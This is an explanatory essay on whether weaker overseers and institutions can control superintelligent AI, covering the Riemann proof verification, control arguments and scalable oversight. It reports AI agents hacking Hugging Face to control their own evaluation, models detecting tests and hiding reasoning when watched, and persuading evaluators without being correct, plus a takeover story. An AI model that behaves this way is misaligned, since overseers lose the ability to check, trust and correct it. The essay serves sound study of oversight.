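# Can Less Capable Overseers Control Superintelligent AI? Institutions, Public Expertise and the Limits of Oversight

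## What it means to oversee a system more capable than its overseers

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking what it does and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. The overseer may be an engineer, a company's safety team, a government agency or another AI system. For a long time, overseers usually had more expertise in the task than the machine. For example, a programmer could read the program, and a doctor could catch a bad diagnosis. Some AI systems now do work that their overseers could not have done and struggle to judge, and several companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at almost everything. Researchers, officials and the companies disagree about whether people and institutions could govern such systems, and how.

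An unusually clear example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Instead of a paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is too much for any person to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Alpöge could not explain all of it either. In a footnote, which Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes, he warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

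Mathematicians established within a day that the proof was right. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran the code through several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and two of those programs have been formally proven never to accept a wrong argument. As Hindustan Times points out, Lean cannot check whether the statement it verifies is the one mathematicians care about, so people also had to confirm that Alpöge's formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which the two communities certified.

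Much of the length turned out to be unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). That version is still code, but Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has begun an account of the ideas for human readers, with help from three AI systems. It is 265 pages long and still has gaps.

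So the overseers could be sure of a result that they did not understand. They owed that to Lean, and most of what AI produces has no equivalent of Lean. Software is a more typical case. In Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company reports that code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, that human review became a bottleneck, and that teams of AI agents now review nearly every change. The share of changes that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, so the AI reviewers may well be catching things that hurried people skimmed past. What people have lost is the overall picture. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Other firms are in a similar position. Kerner (2026), in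 *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. (A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey.)

Paul Christiano expects the same thing to happen to AI development. He helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind modern chatbots. He now advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, and sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. In October 2026 he predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, let alone understand, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher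 Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. People would then have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. This is also risky because the reviewing systems may also be able to hide what they are doing.

### The main terms

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of them, that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists and officials from 13 countries discussed in May, uses the word more strictly, for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. Nobody has built a system that meets either definition. Frontier AI, which does exist, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

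The capability gap is how much better the overseen system is than its overseer at the tasks that matter for oversight. The gap varies by task. A model can be far better than its overseers at number theory or hacking but still poor at planning a wedding, so overseers can run into trouble well before anyone builds a superintelligence. The gap also depends on the overseer's tools. For example, a mathematician can use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify an argument they could never read themselves.

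Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims match what its developers or society intend. Control is the ability to keep a system's effects within chosen limits, and to correct or stop it, whatever its aims. People commonly rely on alignment when they give a trusted friend their house keys, and on control when they lock their valuables in a safe before the plumber comes. The difference matters for AI because nobody can yet confirm by inspection that a model's aims are the intended ones, so an overseer who can't establish alignment may still want control.

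### Four jobs that debates run together

"Oversight" covers at least four separate jobs: understanding how a model works inside, predicting what it will do, judging what it produces, and limiting what it can affect. An overseer may do one well and another badly, so a claim that people can or cannot oversee AI means little unless the speaker specifies which job.

A mechanic who takes an engine apart and finds the worn valve that makes it stall understands the engine. Nobody can do the same for a whole frontier model, because nobody designed its parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a model's internal features emerge from training, which adjusts the strengths of connections between simple processing units until the outputs improve. Researchers can examine a model's internal components and identify some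 worrying behaviour, but they understand the model much less well than the mechanic understands the engine.

*Prediction* does not require knowing how a system works inside. A dog owner can know that the dog will bark at the postman without knowing anything about its brain. Developers predict a model's behaviour in much the same way, by testing it and assuming that it will keep behaving as it did in the tests. This assumption can fail when circumstances change. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A more difficult problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, because good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave outside it. During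 some tests, the written reasoning produced by OpenAI's model o3 included the possibility that it was being tested.

An overseer *judging outputs* is like a diner who cannot cook but can tell that the soup is too salty, though not that it contains salmonella. In an older interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse everything that nobody understands and give up a large part of what the AI could do. There is experimental evidence of this difficulty. In a study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

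*Limiting effects* means capping the damage whatever the system does, as the parent does by giving the child a prepaid card with £20 on it. For an AI system, this means restricting its access (to the internet or cloud computers, for example) and its permissions to do things like run code or move money. The people who checked the Riemann proof also limited effects by running their checkers on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could do nothing. But limits can fail. Christiano and Wiblin recount how, in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face and gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. Even when limits hold, restricting an agent's access and permissions makes it less useful.

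Up to a point, overseers can substitute one job for another. People could accept the Riemann proof without understanding or predicting Claude, because judging the output was enough. A £20 limit makes prediction less urgent. Oversight is hard when no exact check exists and a tight limit would defeat the purpose of having the system, as with an AI agent that designs the next model's training. Overseers then have to rely on understanding and predicting the system, which nobody yet does reliably.

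### Where an overseer can step in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build an AI model. They first collect and filter a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns patterns from that data. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, using feedback from people or, for mathematics and code, automatic checks of the answers. They alternate post-training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software, such as content filters and web-browsing tools, and deploy the system inside the company or to customers. After release, they monitor and update it.

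An overseer can intervene at each stage by removing dangerous material from the data, changing what the training rewards, testing the model before release, narrowing its permissions, refusing to release it, or restricting it after release. Restricting it after release is no longer possible if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone can then download the model and modify it. Outsiders see least of the models that companies run internally. This matters more as companies use their own models to build the next ones, since a model can then affect its successors before any customer has used it.

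### People over the model, the state over the company

Inside an AI company, engineers, safety teams and monitoring software oversee the model. Outside it, legislators, regulators, courts and government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI oversee the company. Insiders are best placed to notice problems, and the state can force a reluctant company to act. Each layer depends on the other, so a failure in either can undo good work in both.

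The people who test a model can do their job without anyone having to act on what they find. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes an apparent example. Researchers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. Rodriguez tells the story as part of an argument for a slowdown, though she also credits OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests.

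If the law is strong but the testing is poor, an agency with the power to block a release will still approve a dangerous model when it has only the company's test results to go on. Those results can look clean because the model detected that it was being tested. Christiano worries about both layers. In an interview excerpted in the newsletter thezvi (2026), he said that risk assessment and governance are "probably not mature enough" to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately. When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent in September 2026, he asked the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Raj, 2026). This places a heavy demand on the outer layer, which would need people able to do the verifying.

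### From Good's machine to the autumn of 2026

The worry about controlling such a system is much older than today's AI. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

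In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed that proviso into what he called the control problem, the question of how the makers of a superintelligent system can keep it from acting against their interests. He sorted the possible answers into limiting what the system can do and shaping its goals, which is roughly today's distinction between control and alignment. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls one of his scenarios, in which an AI agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. In the actual proof, a mathematician chose the approach and a model overtook him near the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, still called the theorem the canary in the coal mine that people had named in advance. Understanding AI also offers a less alarming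 interpretation, that the ability to prove such theorems may not carry over to much outside mathematics and code.

By then the control problem had become a public debate. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI was escaping its makers' control, and that month he and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives"; Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In lectures in Toronto in November, which he and Wiblin published, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and roughly a 50% chance of one if developers built as fast as they could. He added that such figures are subjective opinion and not based on a quantitative model.

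Others thought the alarm was premature. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September that AI systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. The Riemann proof followed two months later. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year. Their miss is a reason to be less confident in forecasts that general superintelligence is far off, though it doesn't show that it is close.

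Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control. He said the plans could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will.

People who have tried to supply that argument, or to show that there is none, hold five main views, and some hold more than one. Some believe that a less capable overseer cannot keep control of a superintelligence. Researchers in scalable oversight believe that weak overseers can check strong systems if they have the right methods. Others think institutions can govern AI without understanding it, much as they govern other things that few officials understand. Advocates of independent public expertise want the state to have its own tools, access and technical staff, whose pay and conclusions do not depend on AI companies. Sceptics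 expect that the industry will capture the bodies meant to oversee it, or that those bodies will produce reports and reassurance without changing what companies build and release.

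## The view that a less capable overseer cannot keep control

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing said that thinking machines, once built, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take over at some stage. Stuart Russell (2022) quotes the lecture in *If We Succeed* and reconstructs Turing's reasoning. Intelligence gives humans power over other species, so if humans build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than they are.

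Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged about ten million years ago, and the human branch became more intelligent. The gorillas' fate now depends on human choices. Russell asks why people should expect to do any better next to a more intelligent machine, according to You On AI's *Stuart Russell*. People clear forests because they want the land, not because they hate the gorillas living there. The comparison is imperfect because gorillas did not design humans, test them or decide which ones to release.

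At a conference in August 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The baby gets its way because the mother cares about it. *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* (eWeek) reports that Hinton expects attempts to subdue AI to fail, because much smarter systems would find ways around them. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, which amounts to giving up on control and relying on alignment.

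There is at least one other case. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects an ant, makes it bite down on a leaf high in a tree, and then grows out of its body to infect more ants. Caleb Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, raises the fungus as a difficulty for his own thesis, that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible. He relies on the premise that anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. The fungus is much less intelligent than the ant and limits it very effectively. Rudnick answers that his premise is only about superintelligences, and an ant isn't one. That rescues the premise from the counterexample, but it also removes most of the reason to believe it, since the premise was plausible as an instance of a general pattern and the fungus breaks the pattern. The fungus also seems to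 work through the ant's muscles and not its brain, so it needs no understanding of what the ant wants. (It did have evolution's help over a very long time, which an AI company doesn't.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the view furthest. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), they expect a superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of the book, they also compare the conflict to one between a modern army and a cavalry regiment from 1825, which would lose to weapons it had never imagined.

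These comparisons make the view vivid, but they don't show where it might go wrong. For that it helps to set out the argument in premises:

1. A superintelligence outperforms all its overseers together, including at predicting what they will do.
2. To supervise a system reliably, an overseer has to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour.
3. An overseer cannot do that when the system is a better strategist and has reason to mislead.
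4. A superintelligence may have reason to mislead.

If all four are true, nobody can count on supervising a superintelligence. This conclusion is weaker than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To support the title, one also has to show that the system would have harmful aims and would win a conflict with humans.

### Better than all its overseers together

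Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks it is a mistake to compare a superintelligence with a single clever person, as people often do, because humans owe most of their power to what they share with each other. An average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, while a genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. So an AI system somewhat smarter than any individual still faces a whole society, which has AI tools too.

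This is a good reason to doubt that the first system to beat the best individual humans could overpower everyone, but a weaker reason to doubt that later systems could. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and a developer can run many copies of a model. The objection doesn't apply to the superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which they define as smarter than humanity collectively. They also reply that nobody would know how to steer society's AI tools either, so those tools might side with each other. Kraus doubts this because he thinks alignment may be easier than they expect and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

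Even a system smarter than humanity collectively may not be able to predict its overseers very well. Grace gives the example of the weather, which is chaotic enough that AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people do, and she thinks human behaviour may also be unpredictable beyond a certain point. An overseer can also make itself harder to predict, for example by choosing which outputs to inspect with a fair die, since intelligence doesn't help predict the roll. The system could still work out the odds of inspection and risk misbehaving if they were low.

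### Telling acceptable behaviour from unacceptable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, argue in the magazine *Nautilus* that control takes more than telling good behaviour from bad. They argue that an overseer would also have to explain an AI's choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They think an overseer could do none of this for a far smarter system. They compare people controlling a superintelligence to an ant controlling the outcome of the American football game being played around it.

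This view is partly right, because a less capable overseer generally cannot predict exactly what a more capable system will do. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted its moves without a machine's help. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer. When he tried to write about a superhumanly intelligent character, his editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

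But the programmers did know that Deep Blue would try to win, and someone playing a much stronger opponent can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to distinguish predicting moves from predicting outcomes. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. At each turn, you have the same expectations about where the two machines will move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because a move you thought unlikely probably has some advantage you missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

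An overseer can predict what outcome a more capable system will reach without predicting the steps it will take, but only if the overseer knows what the system is trying to do. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win at chess. An overseer who can't confirm a system's aims can only predict that it will probably achieve them, whatever they are.

Hunt and Yampolskiy also ask for more than some kinds of oversight require. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, for example, it was enough to verify the result. They reject merely probabilistic confidence when the stakes are this high, but every other safeguard also provides only probabilistic confidence. The important question is therefore how much confidence would be enough, which they don't answer.

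Limits on a system can reduce the number of judgements an overseer has to make, but they can't eliminate them unless the system does nothing. One could also object that an overseer doesn't need to judge behaviour if it refuses every action that nobody has shown to be safe, or builds the system's surroundings so that no action does much damage. But a useful system has to affect something, and someone has to decide which effects to allow. If the system designs a drug, for example, a person will eventually take it.

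### Judging a better strategist

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, who works on risks from AI, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many people apply, and the child has no adult ally to help him choose. He can hold interviews, set work trials and ask for references, but these don't help much, because an applicant who plans to rob him can act like an honest one until he is hired. The applicant only needs to know what the child wants to see and when the child is looking, which is why evaluation awareness, an AI's ability to tell when it is being tested, matters so much.

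The child's position is worse than a developer's in some ways. A developer can interview the same model a thousand times, wiping its memory after each interview and changing one detail to see whether its answers change, which no employer can do with an applicant. Developers can also read the model's written reasoning, and Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to review a system's memories, outputs and emails continuously for signs of malice. An overseer may also have help from AI systems that are weaker than the one in question but better understood, while the child has no help. Computer scientists have proved that, under certain conditions, a weak checker can verify the claims of a much stronger prover that is trying to fool it.

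Chess offers some encouragement too. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero plays far better than any human, but experts find most of its moves comprehensible, according to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*. They can't always say why it preferred one move to another, but they can see why the move was a leading candidate, sometimes after playing out a few variations. Judging a move is easier than finding it. However, AlphaZero was trained only to win, so it had no incentive to choose moves that looked good to a human expert but were secretly bad, which are the moves an overseer has to worry about.

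Yudkowsky and Soares think that tests on weaker systems won't show whether overseers can control stronger ones, because overseers can safely test only systems that couldn't kill them if a test went wrong, and the systems that matter will be able to. They compare trusting the tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why the two kinds of system should be so sharply divided. If capabilities grow gradually, each generation may be similar enough to the last for overseers to learn something from it. The disagreement seems to depend on how suddenly capabilities will grow, since people who expect a sudden jump have little use for evidence from today's models, while people who expect small steps can use it to find out how quickly oversight gets worse.

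### Why a system might mislead

Russell argues that developers will give a system the wrong objective by accident. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, but people are bad at specifying everything they care about. A capable machine with a slightly wrong objective then has a reason to stop people from correcting it, because correction would interfere with that objective. Hinton similarly expects any smart agent to acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control.

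Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on training, which leaves developers unable to check what goals a model has acquired. They argue that a model trained to be helpful could end up with strange goals that become apparent only in new circumstances, just as humans, whom evolution selected for survival and reproduction, ended up craving ice cream.

Grace has several doubts about this. A system can be good at bringing something about without seeking it in every possible way. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It reliably tidies the house but never looks for new ways to do so. Systems may also have only short-term goals. Someone trying to win a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess research. Taking over the world would also require a lot of effort and resources. Grace would like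 romance in her life, and controlling the universe might help, but there are better ways to find it. Kraus adds that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineer who could pause it, test it on well-chosen cases and make changes.

Grace also points out that the same argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they can do things that no individual could. They cause serious problems, but people mostly keep them under some kind of control. She accepts that this could be because corporations consist of humans, who can refuse orders or call the police, but says the argument about AI would then have to include that difference.

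These doubts don't refute the premise that a superintelligence *may* have reason to mislead. As long as nobody can inspect a system's aims, an overseer has to plan for that possibility. But the doubts are reasons not to be certain that things will go badly. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she can't see why anyone would think disaster overwhelmingly likely. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, an estimate Kraus calls premature.

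Kraus also doubts that a hostile system would win, since intelligence isn't the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI called Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over. At the start, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, its makers do no real safety testing, and governments have no meaningful rules. Kraus finds this combination unrealistic. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, some testing and rules were in place. No takeover had followed by early December, but we can't learn much from two weeks.

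### A perfect harm-detector

Some computer scientists have tried to prove the conclusion mathematically, without these uncertain premises. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no harm-detector can determine in finite time, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input would harm humans.

Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. (If one could, you could write a program that asks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite.) Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-detector would solve the halting problem:

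1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful part.
4. Ask the detector whether HaltHarm is harmful. If it answers yes, T halts, and if it answers no, T runs forever.
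5. T and I could have been anything, so the detector solves the halting problem. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, there is no such detector.

For example, T might search through the whole numbers for a counterexample to some conjecture and stop if it finds one. To determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous, the detector would have to settle the conjecture. With a different T, it would have to settle a different conjecture, and no single method can settle them all.

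The proof is correct, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single test that gives the right answer for every program, while leaving open tests that work for many programs and proofs that a particular program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that, at best, overseers will have to tolerate a small error rate. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that the next app won't start a nuclear war.

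More importantly, an overseer can keep control without classifying every program correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if the overseer blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. Computability theory doesn't prevent a cautious overseer from dropping the second requirement. She might spend a day looking for a proof that a program is safe, and refuse to run it if she doesn't find one. She would refuse HaltHarm unless someone had shown that T never halts. She would also refuse many harmless programs, but if her proofs were sound and her definition of harm was right, she would never allow a harmful one.

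The proof also holds regardless of how intelligent the AI or its overseer is. It applies to detecting dangerous behavior in ordinary software such as spreadsheets, and a superintelligent overseer could not build a perfect detector either. So it is not evidence that less capable overseers in particular will fail.

Alfonseca and colleagues answer the cautious overseer by arguing that proofs of safety work only for very restricted programs, such as train-scheduling software. They think a superintelligence that takes in the state of the world and works on poverty or climate change could never be so restricted. They may be right that caution would mean giving up a great deal, but that is a judgement about engineering, which their theorem doesn't settle.

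### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, gave a different reason to think that simple overseers struggle with complicated systems. His law of requisite variety, as quoted by the Cybernetics Society, states that "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of different things that can happen.

Suppose that a system can disturb things in 1,024 ways and that its overseer has 16 possible responses. Suppose also that different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes, just as different soups remain different after a cook adds a teaspoon of salt to each. However the overseer matches responses to disturbances, she has to use at least one response for 64 or more of them, so there are at least 64 possible outcomes. To produce the same outcome every time, she would need 1,024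 responses.

Engineers usually count variety in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. The disturbances then have 10 bits of variety, the responses have 4, and the outcomes have at least 10 − 4 = 6. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the regulator's responses. K stands for buffering, which reduces variety without any response from the regulator, as thick walls keep a house at a steadier temperature whatever the thermostat does. Three bits of buffering would bring the minimum down from 64 outcomes to 8.

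The law suggests that overseers would struggle to control a superintelligence, because it could do far more things than they have responses for. But this depends on the law's assumption about responses, which a working off switch would break by turning a thousand different plans into the same outcome. The law also only counts outcomes, without considering how bad they are, so it treats 64 harmless outcomes as a greater failure of control than two outcomes, one of which is extinction.

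### Must a good regulator be a model?

A theorem that Ashby proved with Roger Conant seems to require overseers to understand what they oversee. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, measured by entropy. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more uniform by favouring whichever was already more common, so it isn't optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it might as well always use the same one. The simplest optimal regulator follows a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

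That is a very weak sense of "model". A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19°C and off above it assigns a response to every temperature, but it doesn't know anything about heat. Despite the paper's title, the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby say that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though they will be unnecessarily complex. Success in the theorem also means uniform outcomes, even if they are bad, so an airport where every plane crashed would count as perfectly regulated.

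*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) has since proved a version that does cover every good regulator. An outside observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But the theorem allows this model to be trivial, so it doesn't show that an overseer needs a detailed understanding of a system either.

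*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the original theorem assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Someone overseeing an AI system sees only part of its state, and the system may be choosing which part to show, so the overseer is in a worse position than the theorem assumes.

### Making the system smaller

Ashby's formula also suggests the main reply to this view, which is that an overseer who can't increase her own variety can reduce the system's. If she cuts the 1,024 disturbances to 16, her 16 responses may be enough. She has to stop the system from using most of its capability on anything that matters, but she doesn't have to match that capability herself.

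Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses a chess program to explain why a system can be beyond someone's understanding in one domain but easy to predict in the wider world. A novice can't imagine everything that a strong program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't knock the board over. The program is safe because its only way of affecting anything is to make legal moves.

Even in chess, a weak player can beat a strong program if the program starts with fewer pieces. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a weak amateur describes playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He estimated his chances of winning an even game at about one in a million. He won 2% of the time when Stockfish started without a rook, about half the time when it started without its two bishops, and 90% of the time when it started without its queen.

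But the handicap an overseer needs to impose depends on how well the system copes with it. Stockfish's designers did not build it to play with missing pieces. Other programmers have trained versions of another chess program, Leela, to do so, and these are much harder to beat. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a near-beginner describes losing several times to a version without its queen and giving up. He then beat a version without its bishops and knights, after about nine games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) says that strong grandmasters can beat a handicapped Leela at blitz, but average ones can't. So someone who had measured the handicap he needed against Stockfish would have badly underestimated the one he needed against Leela.

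Outside chess, the rules are also less secure. A chess program can't move a rook diagonally, but AI agents have already broken out of the computers that were meant to hold them. Hunt and Yampolskiy think that a superintelligence would anticipate every attempt to unplug it, and that there would be so many copies of it that nobody would know what to unplug. This is a problem mainly for overseers who wait, because limits are easier to impose before a system can copy itself, and a system that has never had access to other computers can't have copied itself onto them.

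Limits also make a superintelligence less useful. Yampolskiy has proposed allowing it to answer only yes or no, which would make it harder for it to persuade people to release it. A stricter option is to seal it in a cage that no signal can leave. But as Alfonseca and colleagues point out, the safest box may make the AI useless, which would defeat the purpose of building it. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer that nobody build one. Anyone who wants to use a superintelligence under tight limits has to find limits that hold and still leave it useful. Chess players learned how large a handicap they needed by losing games, but an overseer might not survive a single loss.

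## The view that weak overseers can check strong systems

Researchers in scalable oversight would rather check what a system produces than limit what it can do. They think an overseer can tell good behaviour from bad even when the system is the better strategist.

People who hold this view start from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 2,021,027 could take you all afternoon with pen and paper. If someone tells you the numbers are 1,009 and 2,003, you can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing whether that person is honest or how they found the answer. The gap in difficulty grows with the size of the number. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits, but it can multiply the factors back together in an instant.

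AI developers already use this gap in training. AlphaZero could learn Go by playing against itself, even though no human could have told it what moves to make, because it is easy to see who has won a finished game, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. A legal contract is harder to check. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but paying a lawyer to read the whole contract for one piece of training feedback is too expensive. The model also can't supply a short proof, like a pair of factors, that a long contract has no loopholes.

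### Questioning a more powerful prover

When no short proof exists, the overseer may still be able to learn the truth by asking questions. If you can't tell Coke from Pepsi and a friend says she can, you can test her by flipping a coin to decide which to pour, without letting her see, and asking her what is in the cup. If she is guessing, she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right about each cup and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about ten in a row. If she gets all ten right, you can be almost certain that she tastes a difference, even though you still can't.

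Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A limited *verifier* questions a much more powerful *prover* that may be lying. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast verifier can check the answer by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need longer than the age of the universe. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that the two classes are the same, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. So a prover could prove to someone with an ordinary laptop that White can force a win in a game of Go on an enormous board, provided the game has a turn limit, although the laptop could never work that out by itself.

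The verifier turns the computation into algebra. Two different polynomials (expressions like x² + 3x) of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 values of x. If the prover lies about a polynomial and the verifier picks x at random from a billion values, the chance that the false polynomial matches the true one at that x is at most 10 in a billion. If they don't match, the prover has to defend the wrong value by lying about a simpler polynomial, and the process repeats until the verifier can do the remaining sum without help.

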